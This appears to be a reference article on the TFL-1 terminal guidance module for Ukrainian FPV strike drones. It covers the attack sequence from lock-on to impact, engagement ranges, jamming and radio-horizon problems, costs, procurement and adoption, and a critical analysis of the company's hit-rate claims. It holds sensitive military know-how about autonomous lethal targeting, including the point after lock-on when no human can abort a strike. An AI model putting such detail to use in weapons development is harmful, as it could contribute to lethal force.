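# TFL-1: The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module for FPV strike drones

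## What is TFL-1, and what does it do?

TFL-1 is an add-on module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes for small attack drones. Its onboard computer steers the drone towards a target that the pilot has already chosen, and it can finish the approach if the radio link to the pilot fails. Automatic steering over the last part of a flight is usually called terminal guidance. The company first presented the module publicly on 15 July 2025, as Hubina reported in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Pilots of Ukraine's 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade had been flying drones with it since March, according to their commander.

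TFL-1 is made for FPV (first-person view) strike drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from a camera on the drone. Each drone carries an explosive and blows up with its target, so it can attack only once. The Fourth Law also builds its own FPV drone, the Lupynis-10. According to the company, it can reach targets up to 30 kilometres away with a one-kilogram payload, and less far with a heavier one.

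Flying like this takes two radio signals, one that brings the picture back and one that carries the pilot's commands out. If either drops, the pilot can no longer steer, and the link is most likely to drop near the target. One reason is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the drone's signals with radio noise. Jammers tend to be close to the troops and vehicles they protect, so the noise is strongest where the pilot's signal, after many kilometres, is weakest. Russian jamming increasingly cuts the link in the last seconds of flight, according to the Ukrainian news report *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (24 Канал, July 2026). Losing the link even that late can make the drone miss.

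The other reason is the radio horizon, which can disrupt the link without any enemy action. Drone signals travel in roughly straight lines. High up, the drone has a clear line to the pilot's antenna. As it descends towards a target on the ground, a hill, a wood or, over a long distance, the curve of the Earth blocks that line, and the picture breaks up when the pilot needs it most.

Another common way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unspools the cable as it flies, and the video and commands travel through it, where a jammer cannot reach them. 24 Канал described fibre as the main earlier remedy and said that more and more Ukrainian manufacturers were now turning to AI modules. A cable keeps the pilot in control for the whole flight, as long as it holds, whereas terminal guidance protects against losing the link only after the pilot has marked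 a target.

### The company and its drones

Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law in Kyiv in 2023. He had earlier co-founded Petcube, which sells interactive pet cameras, and he stepped down as its chief executive on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The company's name refers to an imagined addition to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (Ukraine's Arms Monitor, undated). Azhnyuk started a sister company, Odd Systems, at about the same time as The Fourth Law to make thermal cameras for drones. Axon, the American firm best known for the Taser, invested an undisclosed amount in The Fourth Law in February 2026 (Lunden, *Axon makes a strategic investment in The Fourth Law*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 The Fourth Law and Odd Systems announced that they were merging under The Fourth Law's name. They said this was mainly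 because demand for their cameras and guidance systems exceeded what they could produce, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026). The same article reported that more than 70 Ukrainian military units were using the guidance systems. The Odd Systems brand would disappear, but its cameras would keep their names (Stanislavova, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, 2026).

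The company sells TFL-1 inside its own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, and as a module or software licence for other manufacturers. Press reports about "a new AI drone" from Ukraine are therefore sometimes about the same module in a different airframe. Two that come up repeatedly are the Vyriy-10-TFL-1, made by Vyriy, and the Kolibri 10 Advance, made by TAF Industries. All three drones are multi-rotor. Azhnyuk has said the software would move easily to fixed-wing aircraft and even missiles, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that the TFL-1 module itself could not yet go into fixed-wing drones.

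### An attack, step by step

The clearest public accounts of how an attack works come from two groups of reporters who watched The Fourth Law test its guidance near Kyiv. In the test described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a drone carrying no explosive targeted a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road.

A pilot with the call sign Professor took the drone up and steered it with a control stick, as with any FPV drone. During this first stage, the pilot makes every decision, including where to fly, what to look at and whether to go on. The module's only help on the way is what the company calls cruise mode. If jamming cuts the pilot off, the drone holds its course, height and speed until control returns. Cruise mode does not steer toward a target, so the pilot still has to find one once the drone is through the interference.

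Next the pilot looks for a target in the video and marks it. Professor selected the car, checked the monitor and saw a red flash, which meant the module had locked on. At lock-on, the module begins to follow the marked object. This is also when the human decides to attack. The head of the test team, call sign Stab, told NPR that humans select the target, and presented this as a safeguard.

Then Professor let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the moving car. By this phase, the target and the decision to attack are already fixed, and the computer only steers, making constant small corrections to keep the drone on course towards the marked object.

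The operator can still move the aiming point or correct the attack while the link holds, according to 24 Канал. In an undated account, WhoWhatWhy's reporters describe watching a drone target an old Lada under protective nets. A green marker in the middle of the screen turned red at lock-on, and the drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control and broke off the attack to save the Lada for the next run.

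That last intervention depends on a working link. If jamming or terrain cuts the signal after lock-on, the drone continues towards the target, which is the module's purpose, but nobody can call it off. A pilot who notices in the final seconds that the vehicle is the wrong one, or that a civilian has walked up to it, can't stop the attack. No published account describes a test in which the engineers deliberately cut the link, so the public evidence for this part of the sequence is the word of the company and of the soldiers who use the module.

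In tests near Kyiv, a person found and marked the target before TFL-1's onboard computer took over. Some press descriptions make this order unclear. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) says the computer takes over after visually detecting a target, which could mean that the machine finds the target itself. It also calls TFL-1 "fire-and-forget", which is too strong because the pilot can keep watching and correcting for as long as the signal lasts.

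The module also has three operating modes, according to Le Monde reporting that Velhan relayed in November 2025 in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. Green is manual tracking, red is AI targeting, and blue is an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured vehicles. (A neural network is software that learns to recognise things from many examples.) The modes are not described further, and "AI targeting" is a loose label. Blue did not appear in either test, but green and red match the colours of the marker that WhoWhatWhy's reporter saw, which turned red only after the operator had locked on to the car.

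### Following pixels and recognising a vehicle

Terminal guidance is older than TFL-1, and many other drones have some form of it. Azhnyuk claims that his module has a better way of staying on the target. He explained the difference in July 2025 in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, which compared ordinary last-mile targeting to a camera's autofocus.

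A simple tracker of that sort follows a small patch of pixels around the spot the pilot marked. It does not identify the object in the patch. From far away this hardly matters, because a truck is only a few pixels wide and the patch covers most of it. As the drone gets closer, the truck fills much of the frame, and the patch may sit on a wheel, on the edge of the cargo bed or partly on the road behind. The drone flies to wherever the patch ends up. In Azhnyuk's words, the operator can only "hope" that the patch stays somewhere near the centre.

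He said TFL-1 identifies the whole vehicle, follows its outline and flies at its middle. That should make the approach less sensitive to exactly where the pilot put the mark and to changes in the vehicle's appearance as the drone closes in. The company's engineers have made related claims to reporters. Stab told NPR that the network had learned to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage, and WhoWhatWhy reported that the system could tell a truck from a tank and either from a decoy.

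The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much the difference matters in practice. An engineer called Tony, whom Velhan quoted in a passage about the Nemesis brigade's experience with the module, said that many developers were working on AI guidance but that reliable performance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, above all in recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics. A tank is large and has a distinctive shape, while a person at several hundred metres is only a few pixels in a cheap camera's image. The specifications for the Kolibri 10 Advance list objects from one square metre upwards and vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, but these are the manufacturers' numbers and don't show how often recognition succeeds.

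TFL-1 recognises tanks so that it can keep tracking an object that a person has marked, not to choose which tanks to attack.

### How far from the target does the module take over?

Published figures for the distance TFL-1's guidance covers range from under 400 metres to one kilometre. At the launch in July 2025, the company said it covered the final 500 metres, a figure repeated by both Hubina and Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics*. Later reports gave both shorter and longer distances.

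| Source | Date | Drone | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubina; Tech.eu | July 2025 | TFL-1 in general | final 500 m |
| Velhan, relaying Le Monde | November 2025 | FPV drones with TFL-1 | final 400–500 m |
| Ukraine's Arms Monitor | undated | TFL-1 in general | final 500 m |
| Ukraine's Arms Monitor | undated | Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | final 500–1,000 m |
| DroneXL, citing The Times | April 2026 | FPV drones with the company's guidance | about 400 yards (some 370 m) |
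| 24 Канал; DroneXL | July 2026 | Kolibri 10 Advance | lock-on at up to 1,000 m |
| NPR | October 2026 | Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | final 500 m |

The reported ranges probably differ partly because they measure different things. "Up to 1,000 metres" is the greatest distance at which an operator can mark a target under good conditions, while "the final 500 metres" seems closer to a typical handover distance. Pilots can also hand over much nearer the target. In one of the test runs that WhoWhatWhy watched, the team called for an attempt from 200 metres. The range may also depend on the airframe, or the module may have improved between 2025 and 2026. The longer figure for the Kolibri 10 Advance isn't enough to tell, because NPR still gave 500 metres for the Lupynis-10 three months later.

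According to Velhan, a soldier who took part in an early trial said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. This is the only figure that comes from a user; the others come from the companies or have no stated source. Most of the figures roughly agree on a range of 400 to 500 metres. So far, only the manufacturers' specification gives a range of one kilometre.

The distance matters because it determines how long the drone may fly with nobody able to intervene. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the Lupynis-10 a top speed of 80 km/h, or about 22 metres a second. At that speed, the drone covers 400 metres in 18 seconds, 500 metres in 22 or 23, and a kilometre in 45. In 45 seconds, a car can drive a long way, and people can get in or out of it.

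### The first of five planned stages

The Fourth Law describes TFL-1 as the start of a longer programme. Tech.eu listed the company's five stages in July 2025: terminal guidance, terminal guidance for bombing, target detection and engagement, navigation without GPS, and autonomous take-off and landing. The company classes TFL-1's function as Level 1 autonomy. According to DroneXL in July 2026, this means a human picks every target and the machine controls only the final approach after lock-on.

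The bombing stage is already a product, TFL-2, which the company launched in 2025 for drones that drop a munition and fly home. Here too the operator designates the target. The module then times the release and returns control to the operator for the flight back.

At the third stage, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls "autonomous search and destroy", software would take over looking for targets and attack what it found. TFL-1 does not search an area or choose among possible targets, and it begins no attack until a person has marked a target. The French research institute Ifri, in a study of the war's lessons, found that most AI at the front likewise does narrow jobs such as terminal guidance and target tracking, especially where jamming disrupts communications, while human operators keep control of lethal decisions.

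Azhnyuk wants to go beyond terminal guidance to full autonomy. In July 2025 he told the Kyiv Independent that there would "definitely" be single demonstrations of it by the end of that year. He also told WhoWhatWhy that the company was already testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them without a pilot. In December 2026 Stanislavova still described the company's guidance as starting once the pilot has picked a target.

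## What does it cost, and how does it reach drones and army units?

In July 2025, the Kyiv Independent reported that the TFL-1 module added roughly $70 to the cost of an FPV drone. DroneXL later gave the same figure for that October, and in November Velhan, citing Le Monde, gave a range of $50 to $100. A complete drone with TFL-1 costs about $450 to $500 in its daytime versions and more than $1,000 with a thermal camera for night flying.

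The company usually gives the module's cost as a share of the drone's price. At the launch in July 2025, the company put it at 10 to 20%, according to Hubina. By September, Azhnyuk had lowered the figure to about 10% in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Stanislavova reported that the company still gave that figure in December 2026.

The module's reported dollar prices are hard to reconcile with the claim that it adds 10% to a drone's price. In September 2025, Vyriy announced a price of 18,500 hryvnias, about $448, for its Vyriy-10-TFL-1. (Ukrainska Pravda printed $382, but that doesn't match the exchange rate in the rest of its article.) If the module accounts for $70 of the $448, the drone would cost $378 without it, and the module adds nearly 19%. To add only 10%, the module would have to cost about $41, which is less than any reported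 price. Velhan's article put the module at less than 10% of the cost of a typical FPV drone, but even at $50 this is true only of drones that cost more than $500.

Prices for the company's own drone help explain the difference. dev.ua's *"Lupinis" drones from startup The Fourth Law are now available* gave prices for three versions in December 2025. 24 Канал's *В Україні кодифікували нічний дрон Lupynis із тепловізором та ШІ* (2026) gives the latest price, for the night version in July 2026.

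| Complete drone | Date | Price in hryvnias | In dollars, at the September 2025 rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyriy-10-TFL-1 | September 2025 | 18,500 | about $450 | Scroll.media |
| Lupynis, basic version | December 2025 | 18,000 | about $440 | dev.ua |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | December 2025 | 21,000 | about $510 | dev.ua |
| Lupynis with TFL-1 and night guidance | December 2025 | 44,000 | about $1,060 | dev.ua |
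| Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T (thermal camera) | July 2026 | 48,000 | about $1,160 | 24 Канал |

The daytime Lupynis with TFL-1 cost 3,000 hryvnias (about $73) more than the basic version. That is close to the Kyiv Independent's figure and raises the price by 17%. In the same article, Azhnyuk said that autonomy added 10%. dev.ua did not report what else the basic version lacks, so other parts may account for some of the difference.

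The same 3,000 hryvnias would add only about 7% to the price of the night version, because night equipment more than doubles the drone's price. "About 10%" may be fair for expensive drones, but the company's original range of 10 to 20% fits the published prices better for an ordinary daytime drone.

### From separate modules to finished drones

Some army units have bought TFL-1 as a separate part. According to Velhan, one frontline unit was sceptical at first but ordered a batch after a demonstration and later asked for 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade bought 100. Units that buy the module separately can keep using the drones they already have, but somebody must adapt it to each model, which takes time because drones differ in their components, software and dimensions. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*, an article about a competing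 product, described this work as one of the obstacles to mass use at the front.

A manufacturer can integrate TFL-1 once for each model and then sell thousands of identical drones. The Fourth Law therefore also licenses the module to drone makers. In July 2025 it said that more than a dozen major FPV manufacturers had integrated it. Press reports give no licence fees, so it is unclear whether the $70 is only what a manufacturer pays The Fourth Law or also includes the manufacturer's own costs. The company sells the Lupynis drone to the government and the armed forces, either singly or in sets of 100 with a ground control station.

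Vyriy was the first large manufacturer to announce mass production of a drone with TFL-1 built in. According to Scroll.media, the Vyriy-10 was one of the most widely used FPV drones at the front. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, said the company would install TFL-1 across its range. He stressed that the module should barely affect the drone's price, because the drone had to compete with ordinary FPV drones. Vyriy may therefore have accepted a smaller profit on each drone, which would be another reason its price is a poor guide to the module's cost.

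Two more manufacturers followed in 2026. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported in April that Ukrainian Armor had added TFL-1 to its UB60D drone. In July, TAF Industries and The Fourth Law presented the Kolibri 10 Advance, which they had begun developing that spring. TAF is a much bigger outlet for the module than a single brigade buying 100. According to dev.ua, TAF had earlier reported making up to 80,000 drones a month at 20 sites, though nobody has published how many of its drones carry TFL-1. TAF also develops its own AI targeting products, so it had an alternative to buying from The Fourth Law. 24 Канал gave no price for the Kolibri 10 Advance.

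It is less clear whether the limit to multi-rotor drones that Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported still holds. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026) described the company's technology in February as suitable for quadcopters, fixed-wing aircraft, missiles, and ground and sea drones. By December, according to Stanislavova, drone makers were using it in interceptors, bombers and longer-range strike drones as well as FPV drones. But both descriptions cover all of the company's software, and neither article names a fixed-wing drone that carries TFL-1, so the limit may still apply to this module.

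### Codification

A drone or module must be codified before the state can buy it through its main procurement channels. The Defence Procurement Agency's guide for manufacturers, *How a drone manufacturer can supply their product to the Armed Forces*, explains that the armed forces need codification to buy, register, track and write off equipment. The agency has no authority to buy uncodified products.

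The manufacturer submits documents and test results. A commission compares the results with the performance the manufacturer declared and recommends whether to codify the product. A codified product receives a NATO stock code, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. This is why press reports often call the process "NATO codification" and Scroll.media wrote that NATO had codified TFL-1. Ukraine carries out the assessment, and the code does not mean that NATO tested or endorsed the module. The procedure also doesn't require comparing drones with and without TFL-1, so codification can't confirm the company's claims about hit rates.

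Azhnyuk announced in early September 2025 that the module and the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 had passed codification. He said in dev.ua's *Autonomous FPV drone "Lupynis-10-TFL-1" of Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup received NATO codification* that the approval system was much stricter than for ordinary or fibre-optic FPV drones. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products* added that the proving-ground tests had lasted more than a week. Hubina had reported in July that the company's products were codified, but did not say which ones.

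The 58th Brigade was flying drones with TFL-1 from March 2025, about six months before Azhnyuk's announcement, so not every use required codification. Codification allowed the Defence Procurement Agency and units that can buy only codified products to buy the module.

Each drone model fitted with TFL-1 appears to need its own codification, even though the module is already approved. The UB60D with TFL-1 was codified in April 2026, and the night version of the Lupynis and the Kolibri 10 Advance followed in July. A manufacturer adopting the module would therefore have to complete paperwork and tests for each model, in addition to the engineering.

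### Buying with money and with points

According to the Defence Procurement Agency's guide, the state can buy a codified drone through a direct contract, a framework agreement or DOT-Chain Defence. DOT-Chain Defence is an online ordering system where military units choose their equipment and the agency handles the contract, payment and delivery. This gives manufacturers a reason to persuade individual units as well as officials in Kyiv.

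Brave1 Market is an online catalogue of military technology that Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, launched with the Ministry of Digital Transformation in April 2025. It then had more than 1,000 products, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *Ukraine's Brave1 launches 'Amazon-style' marketplace for purchasing defence equipment*. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1 was available through both systems by December 2025. The night version and the Kolibri 10 Advance joined it in July 2026.

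Units can also obtain equipment with points, which they earn for confirmed strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment under the state programme Army of Drones Bonus. The press calls these e-points or e-scores. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* explains that units can exchange the points for Ukrainian-made drones, electronic warfare equipment and other items. In September 2025, one point was worth about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment.

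Under this system, each confirmed strike by a drone with TFL-1 earned the unit one additional point, according to Scroll.media. That point was worth more than half the price of a new Vyriy-10-TFL-1, and over three times the 3,000-hryvnia price difference between the two daytime versions of the Lupynis.

If a unit pays 3,000 hryvnias extra for each of ten drones and achieves three confirmed strikes with them, the three bonus points are worth 30,000 hryvnias, exactly what it paid extra. The unit would recover the money even if TFL-1 had made no difference to the number of hits. The bonus therefore gives units a reason to choose the module regardless of how well it works, which makes rising sales weaker evidence of its effectiveness.

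### How widely do Ukrainian forces use it?

The published adoption figures have risen, but they measure different things. In July 2025, four months after the 58th Brigade started using TFL-1, Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that thousands of modules were at the front. In November, Velhan reported adoption by about 20 brigades. In February 2026, Tech.eu reported that more than 50 military units were using the module and the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, and by December Stanislavova reported more than 70 using the company's guidance systems in general.

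A brigade contains several smaller units, so going from 20 brigades to 50 units doesn't necessarily mean that use more than doubled. The December total may also include units that use only the company's other guidance products. A unit that bought 30 modules to try counts as much as one that flies TFL-1 drones every day. The figures support the claim that TFL-1 spread well beyond its first users, but they don't measure what share of any unit's drones carried it.

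By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with the company's modules every month, according to DroneXL, citing the news site The Defender. A year earlier, Azhnyuk had reported "thousands" in total. Production was still below the company's ambition at the launch, when it said it had designed TFL-1 for production in the hundreds of thousands a month.

A larger number came with the December 2026 merger announcement. Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026) reported that the two companies' products were on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers. That total includes drones with an Odd Systems camera but no TFL-1. Odd Systems had by then made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras, so the cameras alone could account for most of the total.

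### The forecast for mid-2026, and the competition

In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have "autonomy systems like this" within six to nine months, or by mid-June 2026 at the latest. No published count shows what share had terminal guidance by then, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

DroneXL wrote that this kind of guidance was already standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. If so, the forecast came true almost as soon as Azhnyuk made it. But the article gave no numbers, and "standard practice" could mean that most units had some drones with guidance, not that most drones had it. In July 2026, after the deadline, 24 Канал still described the move to AI modules as under way.

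TFL-1 was probably in a minority of the drones, even at tens of thousands of modules a month. TAF alone had reported making up to 80,000 drones of all kinds a month, and Ukraine has many other manufacturers. But Azhnyuk's forecast also covered similar systems, so competitors' products count toward it.

Dwarf Engineering makes a competing module that also combines a cruise mode with automatic steering towards a target the pilot has selected. In 2025 the company was supplying four FPV manufacturers and had enough orders to make 5,000 modules a month, Mezha reported. It said it could increase production to 20,000 a month. Fitting modules to new drone models slows all of these products down, and Dwarf promotes its module as quicker to fit. TAF's own targeting products are also an alternative, though there are no public figures for how many it makes.

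Even at 20,000 a month, Dwarf would not produce enough to put guidance in most drones. The forecast could have come true only if other suppliers and manufacturers' in-house systems made up a large part of the total, and their production is mostly unknown.

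## Does it raise hit rates?

The Fourth Law claims that TFL-1 makes FPV attacks two to four times as successful. In September 2025, when Vyriy began mass production, Azhnyuk said the module had raised "strike effectiveness" by that much, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones—and They're Already Winning*. Two months earlier, the company had claimed two to five times in its launch press release, which Startup Reporter reproduced in *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. The company did not say in either announcement how many launches it had counted, and in September it did not explain why the top of the range had come down.

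The range has since stayed at two to four, even for different drones. EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* repeated it for Ukrainian Armor's UB60D, which is smaller than the ten-inch drones that Vyriy and The Fourth Law make. The module is unlikely to help every airframe by exactly the same amount, so the range is probably a general estimate rather than a measurement of each model.

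Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported a hit rate of around 80% in combat for the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, The Fourth Law's own drone, but did not say who counted the hits, when, or over how many launches.

The wording of the main claim also varies. The July press release referred to the "success of FPV drone missions", Azhnyuk to strike effectiveness, and Resilience Media's *The Fourth Law* to mission success rates. None of these phrases makes clear whether a drone succeeds if it reaches a tank but fails to explode, or explodes but leaves the tank working.

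A hit rate can change by a factor of two depending on how it is defined. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) tallied the results of six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian team that flew ordinary FPV drones. In 43% of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. In about 10% more, it hit but the warhead failed, so counting all impacts would give roughly 53%. The team also turned down some missions because of weather, faults or interference. If those count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30%.

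Comparing impacts per launch for one kind of drone with successes per requested mission for another could therefore make the hit rate appear to double when it hadn't. There is no evidence that The Fourth Law did this, but its published claims don't give enough detail to rule it out.

### How often do ordinary FPV drones hit?

A claim of "two to four times" depends on how often drones hit without the module. If the Lupynis hits 80% of the time, a fourfold improvement implies that an ordinary drone hits 20% of the time, and a twofold improvement implies 40%.

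Azhnyuk himself gave WhoWhatWhy a lower baseline, saying that only about 10% of human-controlled strike drones hit their targets. Two to four times that is 20 to 40%, and reaching 80% would take an eightfold improvement. The 10% baseline, the two-to-four-times claim and the 80% hit rate can't all describe the same pilots in the same conditions.

Estimates from outside the company vary widely too. Frontline operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50% (*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the success rate was 30 to 50% for most units and as little as 10% for new pilots (*Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed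 in combat*, The Christian Science Monitor, autumn 2024).

| Source | Ordinary FPV drones | Twice as good | Four times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azhnyuk, to WhoWhatWhy | about 10% | 20% | 40% |
| CSIS, typical missions | 10–15% | 20–30% | 40–60% |
| CSIS, highly skilled operators | 30–50% | 60–100% | impossible |
| Official in The Christian Science Monitor, most units | 30–50% | 60–100% | impossible |
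| Jajcay, sorties flown | 43% | 86% | impossible |

A fourfold improvement is possible only where ordinary drones hit 25% of the time or less, since no drone can hit more than 100% of the time. Hit rates could be that low for new pilots or in places with heavy jamming, but a good crew that already hits 40% can't quadruple its rate.

Jajcay's records also allow a rough check on how much guidance could add. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. If a module had turned all of those into hits, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%, about 1.7 times as high. The actual gain from overcoming jamming would have been smaller, because some of those drones would have carried dud warheads or lost contact before the pilot found a target. But guidance might also have corrected some of the pilots' own misses, so a doubling is just about conceivable for this team.

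The 43% may be too high a baseline, though. Mortars or bombs from other drones had already hit most of the team's targets, and a damaged vehicle that no longer moves is probably easier to hit than one on the road. The figure also dates from 2024 and early 2025. Axe (2026) argued in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI terminal guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, a claim about the technology as a whole rather than TFL-1 in particular.

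The same caution applies to the most favourable figures, which come from the CSIS study. It found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on those numbers. CSIS described this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges imply an improvement of between 3.5 and eight times. The figures cover guidance systems from several manufacturers, and they are not fully independent of the industry, since CSIS interviewed manufacturers, including Azhnyuk. The definition of a hit is also somewhat loose. Operators expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable" distance of the aiming point, which may be enough to disable a tank but not to destroy it.

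Before TFL-1's public launch, the official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 predicted that AI-guided FPV drones in general could reach a hit rate of about 80%. The later report of 80% for the Lupynis may rest on a real count, but the similar figures from the official and CSIS are weak support for it, because neither measured the Lupynis.

### Results from two units

The only published counts from users of TFL-1 come from Le Monde, as relayed by Velhan in November 2025. An unnamed frontline unit hit the target with all of its first ten launches, including some at targets in "radio shadow". A pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of the Nemesis brigade's first 20 strikes with TFL-1 succeeded.

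The two results may come from quite different settings. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the ten as "trial launches" and the twenty as "combat uses". The people running a trial can choose the target, the weather and the distance. It is also unclear whether Nemesis's 20 "strikes" include drones that crashed before the pilot could lock on.

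Both samples are very small. A 95% confidence interval gives, roughly, the range of true hit rates that would fit a result reasonably well.

| Unit | Hits | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontline unit | 10 of 10 | 100% | about 69–100% |
| Nemesis brigade | about 10 of 20 | about 50% | about 27–73% |

Ten hits in ten launches don't establish a perfect hit rate, because a drone with a true rate of 69% would achieve that in about one in 40 trials of ten launches. Luck is a much weaker explanation for an ordinary drone, which at Jajcay's 43% would do it in about one in 4,600. So the module, the conditions of the trial or both made these launches much easier than ordinary combat sorties.

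The Nemesis result is more informative because it comes from combat. If the count was exactly ten, a general hit rate of 80% is unlikely, because it would produce a result this low only about once in 400 times. The result is clearly better than the 10 to 15% that CSIS gave for typical missions, but it is within the range that skilled pilots achieve without guidance. Nobody has published Nemesis's hit rate with ordinary drones. The module may have tripled that rate if it was 15%, or done almost nothing if it was 45%.

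If both units had the same underlying hit rate, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about once in a hundred times. The conditions almost certainly differed, so combining the results as 20 hits out of 30 would be a mistake.

Neither unit reported flying ordinary drones at similar targets as a control. The intervals account only for chance, not for easy targets, unusually good pilots, or the fact that a unit is more likely to tell a reporter about ten hits out of ten than about three. The results could also understate the hit rate crews would reach with practice, because these were their first launches with an unfamiliar system.

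### Testimony and combat footage

Pilots of the 58th Brigade had used TFL-1 for longer than either unit's reported trials lasted, but the brigade has published no hit rate. Its commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, called the module "a truly effective system" in the company's launch press release and said its abilities showed most in "special missions". That could mean the module helps much more in a few difficult attacks than in routine flights.

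In November 2025, a pilot from the same brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters about one such attack, which hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," Mex said (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

The article does not name the guidance system. TFL-1 is a reasonable guess, given the brigade and Mex's description of software trained on cars and motorcycles. But Mex also described marking a point two to three kilometres from a car and letting the system adjust, and that distance is at least twice the longest published range for TFL-1. Either Mex was using another product, or the quotation was translated inaccurately.

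Even if the strike used TFL-1, it can't establish a hit rate, because the article doesn't say how many similar attempts failed. The strike does illustrate why a single multiplier is hard to interpret. If a target is impossible to hit without guidance, the unguided hit rate is zero and no multiplier can describe the improvement. Against a parked truck with no jammer nearby, the module may add nothing. The average improvement therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind a unit flies.

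The company's combat video has a similar limitation. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* describes the footage, which the company released at the launch in July 2025. Azhnyuk said the aim was to show real combat use, in contrast to a video by the American defence firm Anduril. The footage is good evidence that drones with TFL-1 have hit real targets in the war. But the company chose the clips, and a video of 20 hits could come from 25 launches or 200, so the footage can't be used to estimate a hit rate.

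Videos can make a drone look much more effective than it is. In late 2026 the analyst Marc Lange wrote that most demonstrations of interceptor drones, which chase other drones in the air, produced few or no takedowns despite impressive videos. This is a reason to ask how many attempts were made with TFL-1, though it doesn't indicate how well TFL-1 performs, because hitting a fast aircraft is much harder than hitting a truck.

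Counting hits on video is also difficult because the drone's own camera can't confirm attacks that lose the link, which are the ones where TFL-1 should matter most. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which makes competing guidance software, told Reuters in 2024 that jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation. A unit will underrate the module if it counts every unconfirmed attack as a miss, and may overrate it if it excludes those attacks.

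### What does a successful strike cost?

Even a modest improvement could pay for the module, because a drone that misses is lost anyway. If the module adds 10% to the drone's price, as claimed, the $448 Vyriy-10-TFL-1 would cost about $407 without it. Dividing the price by the hit rate gives the average drone cost per hit. The hit rates here are assumptions based on the company's claims, not measurements.

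| Drone | Price | Assumed hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TFL-1 | $407 | 20% | $2,035 |
| With TFL-1 | $448 | 40% | $1,120 |
| With TFL-1 | $448 | 80% | $560 |

On these assumptions, the module cuts the cost per hit by 45 to 72%. DroneXL estimated a similar range in July 2026, roughly 40 to 70%, and noted that its estimate relied on the manufacturer's claims rather than independent tests.

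The module would pay for itself even if the hit rate fell far short of doubling. If it adds 10% to the drone's price, a 20% hit rate would have to rise only to 22% to cover the increase. Even if the module costs $70, the hit rate would have to rise only to about 24%.

The saving shrinks quickly if the pilots were already good. Suppose a crew hits 43% of the time with ordinary drones, as Jajcay's team did, and 50% with TFL-1, as Nemesis roughly did. The cost per hit then falls from $947 to $896, or about 5%. If the module costs $70, the cost per hit instead rises slightly, from $879 to $896. These figures come from different units with different targets, so the comparison can't measure the module's true effect, but it shows how much the result depends on the baseline hit rate.

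The calculation also leaves out most of what an attack requires. Every launch uses up a warhead, so excluding warheads understates the savings from needing fewer launches. The calculation excludes the crews' pay, training and equipment too, as well as the danger they face. CSIS noted that finishing a mission in fewer attempts gives the enemy less time to find the crew.

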